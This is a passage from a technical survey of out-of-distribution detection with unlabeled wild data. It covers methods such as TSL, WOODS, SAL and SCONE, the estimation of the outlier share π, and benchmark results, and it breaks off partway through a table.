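All these methods need a reasonably good classifier to start from. With only a few labeled images, that classifier is weak, and the structure of the unlabeled data becomes more useful. *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) clusters labeled and unlabeled images together and uses the clusters to decide which unlabeled images are ID. It adds those images to the classifier's training data and uses the rest, including any ID images it missed, as the outliers for outlier exposure. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimal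 Transport for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) approaches the same task with optimal transport, a technique for matching two sets of points so that matched points are as close as possible overall.

*STEP* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2021) is designed for scarce labels. He, Li and colleagues (2022) describe how it works and propose a successor, TSL, in *Topological Structure Learning for Weakly-Supervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Both methods first use SimCLR to train a network on all the images without labels, so that two altered copies of one image get similar features and different images get dissimilar ones. STEP then finds each image's nearest neighbors and learns a new space that draws neighbors together and pushes images apart. ID images should gather around the few labeled ones and outliers should fall elsewhere, so the distance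 to the nearest class center can serve as the score.

He and colleagues criticize STEP for trusting all neighbors equally and for pushing every pair of images apart, including neighbors and members of the same class. TSL makes three changes:

- It holds two images closer together if each is among the other's 12 nearest neighbors than if the relation goes only one way.
- It pushes an image away only from those ranked beyond its 48,000 nearest, which in the CIFAR-10 experiments leaves about 11,000 of 59,000.
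- It draws labeled images of the same class together.

With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and resized Tiny ImageNet photographs as the outliers, adding these changes to STEP one at a time lowered FPR95 from 20.4% to 13.4%, then 7.4%, then 2.8%. These results come from a single run with a fixed random seed. The next table gives averages over repeated runs, with 25 labeled images per class for CIFAR-10 and four for CIFAR-100. About 15% of the unlabeled images were OOD.

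| ID data | Outliers | Yu and Aizawa's method | STEP | TSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet, resized | 31.72% | 20.70% | 5.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN, resized | 32.69% | 3.10% | 0.52% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet, resized | 29.09% | 13.54% | 4.31% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN, resized | 4.92% | 9.81% | 1.76% |

The test outliers were the same images as the unlabeled training outliers. This overlap made little difference for TSL, whose FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 5.14% when He and colleagues held back a fifth of the resized Tiny ImageNet images for testing. STEP's FPR95 rose to 29.29% in the same test.

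A change in image processing mattered much more. He and colleagues put cropped Tiny ImageNet photographs in the unlabeled data. On CIFAR-10, TSL and STEP both had an FPR95 of 0.00% when the test outliers were also cropped, but with resized test outliers, TSL's rose to 42.69% and STEP's to 58.66%. The cropped and resized sets come from the same photographs, so the detectors had apparently learned more about how the images were cropped or resized than about what they show. This also makes Yu and Aizawa's good results with few outliers less impressive, because those outliers were cropped too.

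Splitting CIFAR-10 itself removes this shortcut. One test used its six animal classes as ID and its four vehicle classes as OOD, with 25 labeled images per animal class and unlabeled data that were 40% OOD. On new images, TSL had an FPR95 of 24.90%, compared with 41.91% for STEP.

Sun and Wang (2022), in *Exploiting Mixed Unlabeled Data for Detecting Samples of Seen and Unseen Out-of-Distribution*, also work with few labels, but select likely ID and OOD images from the mixture without a map of neighbors. They do this by adapting the softmax temperature, which divides the raw outputs and so controls how even the class probabilities are.

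## The unknown share of novel inputs

Medix's batch size and the margin in Yu and Aizawa's method both work best when chosen with a rough estimate of how many outliers to expect. But even unlimited wild data may not determine π, the share of novel inputs.

### One dataset, two values of π

Suppose a new disease reaches the orchard, and 10% of the wild photographs show infected leaves. Half of these leaves have no symptoms yet, and their photographs follow the ID distribution exactly. If Q is the distribution of photographs with visible symptoms, then P_out = 0.5P_in + 0.5Q, and

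P_wild = 0.9P_in + 0.1(0.5P_in + 0.5Q) = 0.95P_in + 0.05Q.

The same photographs therefore fit both π = 0.1, with half the outliers looking ordinary, and π = 0.05, with every outlier showing symptoms. We would need other evidence, such as laboratory tests on the leaves, to distinguish between them. Blanchard and colleagues point out that π could also be larger. The data don't rule out even π = 1, in which case P_out equals P_wild.

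Assuming that P_out is *irreducible* with respect to P_in removes the ambiguity. This means that P_out contains no share of P_in, so it can't be written as γP_in + (1 − γ)Q for any distribution Q and any γ above zero. Blanchard and colleagues introduced this condition and proved that if P_wild differs from P_in, exactly one value of π satisfies it. That value is the smallest share of outliers consistent with the wild data, which is 0.05 in the orchard.

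The smaller value is arguably more useful for a detector, since no detector that sees only photographs can pick out the leaves without symptoms. If π counts them as outliers, FPR95 can't fall below half of 95%, or 47.5%. But a grower who wants to know how far the disease has spread needs the larger value.

Irreducibility holds whenever some kind of ID input never occurs among the outliers, even if many outliers look like ID inputs. In *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*, Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023) consider this reasonable for many classification tasks, because most classes have some unmistakable members, but they also give examples where it fails. One is estimating how much of a radiation detector's signal comes from cesium-137, using laboratory measurements of a pure cesium sample. Background radiation usually includes all the energies that cesium emits, so no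 measurement is unmistakably cesium.

### Reading π off the smallest ratio

The earlier formula for the ratio of wild to ID density also shows how to estimate π:

p_wild(x)/p_in(x) = (1 − π) + π · p_out(x)/p_in(x).

Under irreducibility, the minimum of p_out/p_in is zero, so the minimum of the left-hand side is the ID share, 1 − π. Without irreducibility, the minimum of the left-hand side is the *largest possible* ID share. In the orchard, p_out/p_in never falls below 0.5, so this minimum is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. An estimator that takes 0.95 as the true ID share puts π at 0.05 instead of 0.1. When irreducibility fails, this kind of estimate of π is always too low, and more data will not correct it.

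A detector makes the ratio measurable. Since it can't accept a negative number of outliers, A_wild is at least (1 − π)A_in, and therefore

π ≥ 1 − A_wild/A_in.

This bound tightens as the detector accepts fewer outliers, so it helps to look at strict thresholds that accept only the most familiar inputs. The table gives made-up measurements for a detector at four thresholds, with a true π of 0.1.

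| ID inputs accepted | Wild inputs accepted | Ratio | Implied π |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 87.5% | 0.921 | 7.9% |
| 50% | 45.5% | 0.910 | 9.0% |
| 20% | 18.0% | 0.900 | 10.0% |
| 0.5% (10 of 2,000) | 0.4% (8 of 2,000) | 0.800 | 20.0% |

In the first two rows, some outliers still pass, so the implied π is too low. At the third threshold, no outliers pass and the implied π is exact. The last row is wrong because it depends on a handful of inputs. Chance produced eight wild inputs, but nine would have given the correct π. Taking the smallest ratio would select this row.

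### A lower bound without an upper one

Blanchard and colleagues handle the noise by allowing for sampling error in both rates. With ε_n and ε_m as the allowances for the wild and ID samples, their lower bound on π is

1 − (A_wild + ε_n)/(A_in − ε_m),

maximized over the available detectors. It requires no assumption about P_in or P_out, and it remains valid when irreducibility fails, because the true π can then only be larger.

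Suppose π = 0.1 and a single detector, chosen in advance, accepts 95% of ID inputs and no outliers. If each sample has 25,000 inputs, using Hoeffding's inequality to allow for sampling error gives a lower bound on π of 0.081 at 95% confidence. With 1,000 inputs in each sample, the bound is only 0.002. Searching over many detectors requires a larger allowance for sampling error, which lowers the bound further.

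A lower bound on the share of novel inputs also serves as a statistical test. If the bound is positive, an operator can conclude, at the stated confidence, that the wild data contain some outliers.

Blanchard and colleagues prove that no upper confidence bound on π can be both useful and valid for every pair of distributions, unless the set of possible inputs is finite. Outliers can be arbitrarily hard to distinguish from ID inputs, so a finite sample that appears to have no outliers may still contain many. An operator can learn from the data that at least 3% of inputs are novel, but not that at most 5% are. If a guarantee requires an upper bound on π, that bound has to come from a source other than the data.

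They also construct an estimator that converges to the irreducible π as both samples grow, but show that no estimator has a guaranteed rate of convergence for all distributions. One reason is that irreducibility allows the ID inputs that reveal π, those where p_out/p_in approaches zero, to be extremely rare. *A Variational Approach for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2019) describes a stronger condition that excludes this case by requiring the ratio to reach zero on a positive share of the ID data.

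### Practical estimators

Blanchard and colleagues' estimator is impractical to compute. *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions* (Ramaswamy et al., 2016) introduced the first practical method with a convergence guarantee. It tries candidate values c for the ID share, subtracting c·P_in from P_wild and checking whether the remainder could still be a probability distribution. Once c exceeds the largest possible ID share, the remainder becomes negative for some inputs. To detect this without estimating densities, the method represents each distribution by an average of features computed with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. It then looks for the value of c at which the remainder starts to move away from every valid distribution.

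On four small datasets (waveform, mushroom, pageblocks and shuttle), one version of the method had an average absolute error between 0.042 and 0.193 with 400 samples in total, and between 0.015 and 0.039 with 3,200. An error of 0.03 is minor when the ID share is about a half, but at π = 0.1 it could mean estimating 700 or 1,300 outliers in 10,000 inputs instead of 1,000.

Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, report that the kernel method does poorly on high-dimensional data and scales badly to large datasets. Their alternative, Best Bin Estimation, first reduces each input to one number, the output of a classifier trained to separate labeled from unlabeled data. Lin (2018), in *A Flexible Procedure for Mixture Proportion Estimation in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, had already proposed such a reduction, followed by an estimator from multiple testing,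 the statistics of testing many hypotheses at once.

Best Bin Estimation computes A_wild/A_in at every threshold on held-out data, as in the table above. It picks the threshold that minimizes the sum of this ratio and an error allowance inversely proportional to A_in. The allowance is very large for the last row of the table, so the method avoids that row. With 2,000 inputs in each sample, it would pick the first row and estimate π at 7.9%, giving up some accuracy to avoid an unreliable estimate. It would pick the second row only with more than 50,000 inputs in each sample.

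The guarantee requires a threshold above which the classifier scores a reasonable share of ID inputs and no outliers. If some outliers do score that high, the estimate of π is too low by about π · A_out/A_in at that threshold. If none do, the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Garg and colleagues found in experiments that classifiers often score almost no outliers above such a threshold, and that their method beat earlier estimators on image and text data. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) still uses the method to estimate the share of positives.

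### When irreducibility fails

Zhu and colleagues show that outside information can recover π in cases like the orchard's. Suppose a laboratory tests some of the leaves that look ordinary and finds the new disease in 1 of every 19. Of 10,000 wild photographs, 9,500 look ordinary and 500 show symptoms. Their method, SuMPE, then takes three steps:

1. Discard each ordinary-looking photograph with probability 1/19, which leaves about 9,000 of them, and keep all 500 with symptoms.
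2. Estimate the largest possible ID share of the 9,500 that remain, using any existing method. The answer is 9,000/9,500, or 0.947.
3. Multiply by the share of photographs kept, 0.95. The result is 0.90, so π is 0.1.

This step discards as many ordinary-looking photographs as there were infected leaves hidden among them. In general, the method needs an upper limit on the probability that an input is in-distribution, and the limit must be exact for at least some inputs. A looser limit still helps, or at worst does no harm.

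The experiments tested four existing estimators with and without SuMPE, in ten setups where irreducibility fails. Adding SuMPE reduced the average error in 38 of the 40 comparisons. For simulated radiation measurements, the kernel method's error fell from 0.163 to 0.042. SuMPE had information that the original estimators lacked, so these results mostly confirm that the information is useful. Using SuMPE also requires working out, for each application, where such information could come from.

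Yao and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, tried to estimate π without assuming irreducibility. According to Zhu and colleagues, Yao's code moves the 10% of wild inputs that look most typical of the known class into the ID sample before estimating π. They prove that an idealized version of this step always raises the estimate. This can help when irreducibility fails and the estimate is too low, but it introduces an error when irreducibility holds.

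More recent work mostly varies the assumptions. *Modeling positive and unlabeled data with a generalized additive density ratio model* (2025) restricts the form of the density ratio so that only one value of π fits the data. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (2026) uses no pure sample and estimates the shares from two unlabeled mixtures with different proportions. Photographs from two seasons could be such a pair. *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025) discusses estimators that match a scaled-down copy of the known class's density to the unlabeled data. These tend to overestimate the known class's share, but they can be corrected with a penalty that stops the copy from exceeding the unlabeled density anywhere.

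### Which methods need π

Ranking inputs doesn't require π, which is why WOODS and SAL can ignore it. Even the share of a detector's abstentions that are mistakes hardly depends on π when π is small. That share is

(1 − π) × (share of ID inputs rejected) / (share of wild inputs rejected).

Suppose a detector rejects 5% of ID inputs and 12.5% of wild inputs. An operator who doesn't know π can still conclude that at most 40% of the detector's abstentions are mistakes. If π is 0.1, the exact figure is 36%. Blanchard and colleagues give a version of this bound that allows for sampling error.

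Methods that minimize an overall error rate do need π. The main example is the method of Zhang and colleagues for augmented classes, which rearranges the mixture formula to πp_out = p_wild − (1 − π)p_in. Let ℓ(x) be the classifier's loss on input x when the right answer is "novel", and let E_in, E_out and E_wild be averages over the three distributions. Averaging ℓ over both sides gives the corrected risk:

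πE_out[ℓ] = E_wild[ℓ] − (1 − π)E_in[ℓ].

Both averages on the right are measurable. The full training objective adds (1 − π) times the ordinary classification loss on labeled ID data. Zhang and colleagues estimate π with Ramaswamy and colleagues' kernel method.

An error in π can make the corrected risk meaningless. To see this, let ℓ be 1 if the classifier accepts an input and 0 if it answers "novel", so that the averages are the familiar acceptance rates. With a true π of 0.1, A_in = 95% and A_wild = 87.5%, the formula gives these results:

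| Assumed π | Estimate of π · A_out | Implied OOD acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.0275 | −55% |
| 0.1 | 0.0200 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.1150 | 57.5% |

An acceptance rate cannot be negative, and the negative estimate here comes from assuming the wrong share of novel inputs, not from sampling noise. If the true share is π and the assumed share is π̂, the estimate contains an extra term, (π̂ − π)E_in[ℓ]. This term penalizes the classifier for accepting ID inputs when π̂ is too high and rewards it for accepting them when π̂ is too low.

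The damage to the trained classifier can be milder than the table suggests. Suppose that data are unlimited, every mistake counts equally and the known classes are easy to tell apart. Algebra then shows that the best classifier under the corrected risk labels an input novel when p_out/p_in exceeds (1 + π − 2π̂)/π. With π = 0.1, the correct cutoff is 9, but it becomes 10 if π̂ is 0.05 and 7 if π̂ is 0.2. The error in π̂ moves the cutoff without changing the ranking of inputs, so an operator can undo most of the harm by resetting the threshold on held-out ID data.

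### Negative losses and overfitting

With limited data and a large network, the subtraction causes a worse problem. The corrected risk is lower when the network classifies wild images as novel and labeled ID images as not novel. A network that memorizes its training data does both perfectly. Then E_wild[ℓ] = 0 and E_in[ℓ] = 1, so at π = 0.1 the estimate is 0 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.9, even though the true quantity can't be negative.

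With cross-entropy as the loss, the objective has no lower limit. The formula subtracts the loss for the answer "novel" on ID images, and that loss grows without bound as the network's probability of "novel" approaches zero. Training can therefore keep lowering the objective by making the network more certain about images it has memorized.

As a remedy, Kiryo and colleagues proposed in 2017 to clip the estimated loss at zero, the lowest value the true loss can take, so that pushing the estimate below zero doesn't reduce the training loss any further. Garg and colleagues describe this method as the state of the art at the time of their paper.

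The effect of clipping also depends on π. Suppose that π is 0.1, the training procedure assumes 0.05, and the network accepts 95% of ID inputs. The estimate reaches zero when A_wild falls to 0.95 × 95% = 90.25%. The network still accepts 47.5% of outliers at that point, but the loss no longer pushes it to reject them. If the procedure assumes 0.2 instead, the estimate reaches zero only when A_wild falls to 76%. A detector that also accepts 95% of the ID inputs in the wild data can't go below 85.5%, even if it rejects every outlier. The network can therefore memorize and reject ID inputs amounting to almost a tenth of the wild data before the clip has any effect.

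Garg and colleagues avoid the subtraction. In each pass through the data, their training method ranks the wild inputs by their loss when labeled as outliers. It discards the share 1 − π̂ with the highest loss, since these look most like ID inputs, and trains on the rest as outliers. From 10,000 wild inputs, it keeps 1,000 if π̂ is 0.1. This keeps the network from memorizing the discarded ID inputs as outliers. Garg and colleagues alternate this step with Best Bin Estimation, so that a better classifier gives a better estimate of π and vice versa.

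For this method, a low estimate is probably safer than a high one. If π is 0.1 and π̂ is 0.05, the method trains on 500 inputs that are likely to be mostly real outliers. If π̂ is 0.2, it trains on 2,000, and at least half of them must be ID. The failure of irreducibility pushes estimates down, which is the safer direction.

### Small π in methods that never use it

A method that does not use π may still do worse when π is small, because the wild data then contain less information about outliers. Katz-Samuels and colleagues measured this with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and 300K Random Images as the outliers in both the wild data and the test data. The table gives FPR95.

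| π | Outlier exposure | Energy training | WOODS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 75.33% | 66.91% | 62.48% |
| 0.1 | 72.18% | 64.24% | 55.51% |
| 0.2 | 65.40% | 56.07% | 49.87% |
| 0.5 | 53.70% | 48.12% | 45.00% |
| 1.0 | 44.29% | 43.42% | 45.61% |

At π = 1, WOODS has no advantage because the wild data contains no ID images, so its constraints have little effect. Its lead over outlier exposure grows to almost 17 points at π = 0.1, then shrinks to 13 at π = 0.05, where all three methods do badly. WOODS is less sensitive to contamination than the other two, but it still loses 17 points between π = 1 and π = 0.05, compared with 31 for outlier exposure.

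On CIFAR-10, the errors are lower but grow by a larger factor. As π falls from 1 to 0.05, FPR95 rises from 10.43% to 33.69% for outlier exposure and from 10.01% to 24.39% for WOODS.

The pattern is similar when the test outliers come from collections that were not in the wild data. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, FPR95 averaged over the five usual test collections rises from 45.0% at π = 1 to 75.4% at π = 0.05 for outlier exposure, and from 46.6% to 59.1% for WOODS. Results differ widely between collections. With pure outliers, FPR95 on house numbers is 46.5% for outlier exposure and 62.1% for WOODS.

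Classification accuracy doesn't drop in the same way. On CIFAR-100, WOODS's accuracy was between 75.3% and 75.9% at every value of π. This agrees with its guarantee, where π appears only in the bound on OOD errors.

Part of the decline comes from having fewer outliers per batch. Over 50 passes through 25,000 images, the network trains on roughly 1.25 million outlier images at π = 1 and 62,500 at π = 0.05, counting repeats. An experiment that held the number of outliers fixed while adding ID images would separate this effect from that of contamination. An operator could get worse results than the benchmark, which keeps drawing images from a large pool. With 25,000 wild images at π = 0.05, the operator would have only 1,250 outliers, and the network would train on the same ones 50 times.

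### How pure SAL's candidates are

SAL seems almost unaffected by small π. Du and colleagues varied π with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and Textures as the outliers, and reported the filter's two error rates and the final FPR95. We can calculate from these rates what the filter passes to the detector for every 1,000 wild inputs.

| π | Outliers missed | ID inputs wrongly selected | OOD candidates | ID candidates | OOD share of candidates | Final FPR95 |
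|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 37% | 3.1% | 32 | 29 | 52% | 5.77% |
| 0.1 | 30% | 3.7% | 70 | 33 | 68% | 5.73% |
| 0.2 | 22% | 4.5% | 156 | 36 | 81% | 5.71% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 4.7% | 400 | 24 | 94% | 5.64% |
| 0.9 | 26% | 4.8% | 666 | 5 | 99% | 5.88% |

At π = 0.05, nearly half of the candidate outliers are ordinary CIFAR images, yet FPR95 is about the same as when almost none are. The filter also gets worse as π falls from 0.5, and at π = 0.05 it misses 37% of the actual outliers. This may be because fewer outliers have less influence on the direction v.

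Part of the explanation is that, at π = 0.05, the filter raises the OOD share from 5% to 52%, so the detector learns from a much richer mixture than the wild data. But the ID images that make up the other 48% of the candidates are atypical, coming from only about 3% of the ID distribution. If they form recognizable types, those types are about 16 times as common among the candidates as in the ID data, so the detector will learn to reject them. FPR95 may not reflect this damage, because it allows the detector to reject 5% of ID inputs, which can include these atypical images. A 1% limit would be a stricter test.

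The results also come from a single pair of datasets and stop at π = 0.05. SAL's threshold lets through up to about 5% of ID inputs whatever π is, so purity falls as outliers become rarer. If the filter's error rates at π = 0.05 still applied at π = 0.01, it would select about 6 outliers and 31 ID images from every 1,000 wild inputs, and only 17% of the candidates would be OOD. The same problem appears in an upper bound that Du and colleagues prove on the trained detector's error. One term of the bound contains the factor (1 − π)/π, the number of ID inputs per outlier in the wild data. This factor is 9 at π = 0.1, 19 at π = 0.05 and 99 at π = 0.01. Raising the threshold would keep out more ID images but miss more outliers, and choosing the right balance would require at least a rough estimate of π.

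## Deployment data that change after training

Training on wild data fits a detector to one period of deployment, and later inputs may differ. OOD inputs may become rarer or more common, which barely affects the detector. New kinds of OOD input may appear, and these can remove most of the improvement the detector gained from the wild data. Images of known classes may also start to look different, which can make the classifier perform worse than it did before that training.

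### A change in the share of OOD inputs

Suppose π falls from 0.1 to 0.02 while P_in and P_out stay the same. FPR95 and a threshold set on ID data don't depend on π, so a detector that accepted 95% of ID inputs and 20% of OOD inputs still accepts the same percentages. However, a larger share of its abstentions are now mistakes.

The overall rejection rate in this example is 5% plus 75% of π, so it falls from 12.5% to 6.5%. An operator could watch that rate for signs that π has changed, but a dirty camera can also raise the rate.

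A quota is less stable than a threshold. Suppose the operator always rejects the most suspicious 12.5% of inputs. At π = 0.02, OOD inputs account for at most 2 of those 12.5 percentage points, so the operator must reject at least 10.7% of ID inputs.

### New kinds of OOD input

The setting is non-stationary when new kinds of OOD input appear after training. Katz-Samuels and colleagues simulate this by using 300K Random Images as the wild outliers. The table gives FPR95 on CIFAR-100, with π = 0.1 for WOODS. The scores in the last two columns use no wild data, and the ASH figures come from Du and colleagues.

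| Test collection | WOODS, matching wild outliers | WOODS, 300K Random Images | ASH | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.52% | 71.67% | 21.36% | 85.82% |
| LSUN cropped | 0.93% | 15.03% | 15.27% | 35.32% |
| LSUN resized | 0.38% | 59.27% | 68.18% | 79.47% |
| Textures | 17.92% | 61.38% | 40.87% | 79.41% |
| Places365 | 37.90% | 64.19% | 68.37% | 80.56% |
| Average | 11.53% | 54.31% | 42.81% | 72.12% |

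With the broader outlier set, WOODS does worse on average than ASH. The comparison isn't quite even, because ASH's classifier trained on all 50,000 labeled images and WOODS fine-tuned on only half of them. The gap also depends on the measure, and in average AUROC it was only 0.4 points (87.4% for WOODS and 87.8% for ASH). Still, based on these figures, an operator who expects the OOD inputs to keep changing has little reason to prefer WOODS. The wild data did improve the energy score, which had an average error of 72.12% without them.

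Mismatch may not be the main cause of the loss. On held-out images from 300K Random Images, WOODS had an FPR95 of 55.5%, so it did no better on the collection in its wild data than on the five others. House numbers look much alike, so a network can learn to spot them from a contaminated sample, but 300K Random Images seems too varied to learn at π = 0.1. Real wild data could be either uniform or varied.

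Du and colleagues ran the same kind of test for SAL, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data.

| Test collection | WOODS, FPR95 | SAL, FPR95 | WOODS, AUROC | SAL, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 5.70% | 4.94% | 98.54% | 97.53% |
| LSUN cropped | 1.31% | 2.73% | 99.66% | 98.23% |
| LSUN resized | 4.13% | 3.46% | 99.01% | 98.15% |
| Textures | 17.92% | 11.60% | 96.43% | 97.21% |
| Places365 | 19.14% | 14.76% | 95.74% | 96.25% |
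| Average | 9.64% | 7.50% | 97.88% | 97.47% |

SAL has a lower average FPR95 than WOODS, but its lead is much smaller than in the stationary setting, where its error was less than a fifth of WOODS's. Its average AUROC is slightly lower than that of WOODS, and it makes twice as many errors on cropped LSUN images. Both methods do slightly better than KNN+, the best ID-only method in the paper's CIFAR-10 comparison, which scores an input by its distance from the nearest training images. KNN+ has an average FPR95 of 10.30%, again with twice as many labels.

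Katz-Samuels and colleagues expect WOODS to have an advantage in this setting because it uses the energy score, which works to some extent without wild data, while SAL's separate output has to learn everything from the candidates. The cropped LSUN result fits their argument. Of the five collections, cropped LSUN is the one on which the untrained energy score does best, with an FPR95 of 8.26% on CIFAR-10, and the only one on which WOODS has a lower error than SAL. On the other four, any help from the energy score was smaller than the benefit of SAL's filter and training.

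The change in image processing that hurt TSL and STEP also affects SAL. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, Du and colleagues put cropped Tiny ImageNet photographs in the wild data and tested on resized ones. FPR95 was 43.11% for SAL, 57.52% for TSL and 72.31% for STEP. When the two sets were swapped, SAL's FPR95 was 19.30%.

### Known classes that look different

The two-part mixture leaves out covariate shift, such as noise from a failing sensor in the orchard's camera. Bai and colleagues add a third part for it:

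P_wild = (1 − π − π_c)P_in + π_cP_cov + πP_out.

P_cov is the distribution of altered inputs of known classes, π_c is their share, and π is still the share of OOD inputs.

On such data WOODS learns to reject the noisy photographs, because its constraints protect only the labeled ones, which are all clean.

This training also harms the classification of noisy images. To reject an image, the network has to raise the image's energy, and the slope of the energy with respect to each class's raw output is minus that class's softmax probability. If the classifier gives scab 90% and rust 10%, a small step that raises the energy lowers the output for scab nine times as much as the output for rust. The gap between the two outputs narrows, and repeated steps push the probabilities toward equality.

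Bai and colleagues demonstrated the problem on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their wild data were 30% corrupted digits, 40% pictures of clothing and 30% clean digits. After training with WOODS, the classifier labeled 97.88% of clean digits correctly but only 88.10% of corrupted ones. WOODS detected the clothing nearly perfectly, with an FPR95 of 0.194%, so someone who checked only clean accuracy and FPR95 would have missed the lower accuracy on corrupted digits.

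### The energy margin

Bai and colleagues' method, SCONE, changes one number in WOODS. WOODS requires ID inputs to have energy below zero, which is also the threshold for rejection. SCONE requires their energy to be below a negative margin η, such as −10, and leaves the threshold at zero. The rejection loss on ID inputs becomes σ(w(E(x) − η)), and the augmented Lagrangian method enforces the limit as before. On MNIST, this raised accuracy on corrupted digits to 96.51%.

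A noisy leaf should have features close to those of a clean leaf. If the clean leaf has an energy of −12, the noisy leaf could have positive energy only if the network's outputs changed very steeply between the two.

Bai and colleagues prove a version of this for two classes. Let d be the difference between the two raw outputs, so that the sign of d decides the class. The proof makes three assumptions:

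- every altered input lies within a distance δ of a clean input of the same class in feature space,
- d changes by at most L per unit of distance,
- every clean input satisfies both constraints.

A clean input with energy below η then has |d| > −2η − 2 log 2. Altering the input changes d by at most Lδ, so the sign of d cannot flip if η < −log 2 − Lδ/2. With Lδ = 4, a margin of η = −3 is enough, because |d| is above 4.6 on clean inputs and therefore above 0.6 on altered ones.

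The proposition also states that the detector accepts every altered input, but this is trivially true because the detector in the proof never rejects any input. The proof sets the two raw outputs to d/2 and −d/2, which makes the energy at most −log 2 for every input. The classification claim holds, but it depends on L staying fixed. A network can also meet a stricter margin by scaling up all its outputs, which increases L in proportion.

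In experiments, the margin works but has a drawback. The next table gives results for CIFAR-10 with house numbers as the outliers at π = 0.1. Images altered by Gaussian noise make up half of the wild data (π_c = 0.5). The last column is the share of held-out wild data that the detector rejects.

| Margin η | Accuracy on noisy images | FPR95 | Wild data rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (WOODS) | 52.8% | 2.1% | 58.5% |
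| −2 | 58.5% | 3.2% | 55.5% |
| −10 | 84.7% | 10.9% | 17.3% |
| −20 | 84.6% | 19.0% | 16.2% |
| −50 | 84.6% | 19.2% | 16.2% |

With no margin, the detector rejects 58.5% of the wild data, close to the 60% that are either noisy or OOD. At η = −10 the rejection rate falls to 17.3%, so the detector has stopped rejecting most of the noisy images. Bai and colleagues choose η by looking for this sudden drop, which requires no labels or known outliers. The drop would be smaller, and probably harder to find, if only 5% of the data were noisy instead of half.

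### What the margin gains and costs

The next table compares WOODS and SCONE on all five outlier collections, again with π = 0.1 and π_c = 0.5. The original classifier labels 75.05% of the noisy images correctly.

| Outliers | Noisy accuracy, WOODS | Noisy accuracy, SCONE | FPR95, energy score without wild data | FPR95, WOODS | FPR95, SCONE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 52.76% | 84.69% | 35.59% | 2.11% | 10.86% |
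| LSUN cropped | 76.90% | 84.58% | 8.26% | 1.80% | 10.23% |
| LSUN resized | 78.75% | 80.31% | 27.58% | 0.60% | 0.87% |
| Textures | 83.14% | 85.56% | 52.79% | 39.10% | 37.15% |
| Places365 | 54.58% | 85.21% | 40.14% | 30.48% | 37.56% |

WOODS badly damaged the classifier with two of the collections, but with the other three it labeled noisy images more accurately than the original classifier. Outlier exposure and energy training damaged the classifier on all five of the same mixtures. With house numbers, energy training cut accuracy on noisy images to 20.74%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

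SCONE has the best accuracy on noisy images in every row, but it loses much of the detection performance that WOODS gained from the wild data. Its FPR95 is worse than that of the energy score with no wild data on cropped LSUN images, and only slightly better on Places365. Bai and colleagues found the same pattern when they used 100 ImageNet classes as the ID data and photographs of plants as the outliers. SCONE raised accuracy on noisy images from 44.46% to 65.34%, but also raised FPR95 from 10.50% to 27.13%.

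Whether the trade-off is worthwhile also depends on how common the altered images are. With house numbers as the outliers and noisy images making up 10% of the wild data, SCONE's accuracy on the noisy images was 4.6 points higher than that of WOODS (78.27% against 73.65%), but its FPR95 was 10.61%, against 1.47% for WOODS.

SCONE's benefit also depends on the kind of alteration. Bai and colleagues tested 19 kinds, and SCONE improved accuracy by more than 10 points on six of them, mostly types of noise. On images blurred by frosted glass, accuracy rose from 38.22% with WOODS to 69.32% with SCONE. On images blurred by an out-of-focus lens, WOODS already had an accuracy of 94.76%, and SCONE added only 0.1 points while raising FPR95 from 0.88% to 11.19%. An operator would benefit from checking accuracy on a few altered images before adding a margin.

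These measures do not show how many noisy images the system would label in use, which an operator would want to know. The accuracy figures count every noisy image, including those that the detector rejects, and FPR95 uses a threshold set on clean images.

### Drift and outliers can look identical

SCONE relies on altered images being closer to the ID data than outliers are. A new disease that closely resembles an old one could be nearer to the training photographs than a very noisy picture of scab, and the margin would then protect the wrong images.

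*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) proves that no method can rule out such errors from unlabeled data alone. The argument compares two orchards, starting from the 5% of ordinary leaf photographs with the most suspicious scores. In the first orchard, photographs like these become more common because the camera is failing, and there are no outliers. In the second, the ordinary leaves look as they always did, but 10% of the photographs show a new disease, with scores distributed exactly like those of the suspicious 5%.

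The scores in the two streams have the same distribution, so a detector that uses only unlabeled scores has to treat the orchards alike. Suspicious photographs make up 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5% of each stream. To reject at most 5% of ID inputs in the orchard with the failing camera, the detector can reject at most 5/14.5 of the suspicious photographs, or about 34%. It then catches at most 34% of the diseased leaves in the other orchard. In general, the detector can catch at most a fraction α/(π + α(1 − π)) of the OOD inputs.

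This is a worst case, very different from house numbers among CIFAR photographs. But it means that a method without labels needs some assumption about how drift and outliers differ, such as SCONE's assumption about closeness.

### Asking people to label a few wild inputs

A person looking at the photographs can often tell a noisy leaf from a new disease. In *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback*, Bai, Du and colleagues (2024) have an annotator label some of the images in the three-part mixture. They rank the wild images by SAL's filtering score τ and give the highest-scoring ones to the annotator, who assigns each image to a known class or marks it as belonging to none. Images of known classes join the classifier's training data. A separate output, like SAL's, learns to distinguish ID images from those the annotator marked as OOD.

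The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with Textures as the outliers, π = 0.1 and π_c = 0.5.

| Labeled wild images | Accuracy on noisy images | FPR95 |
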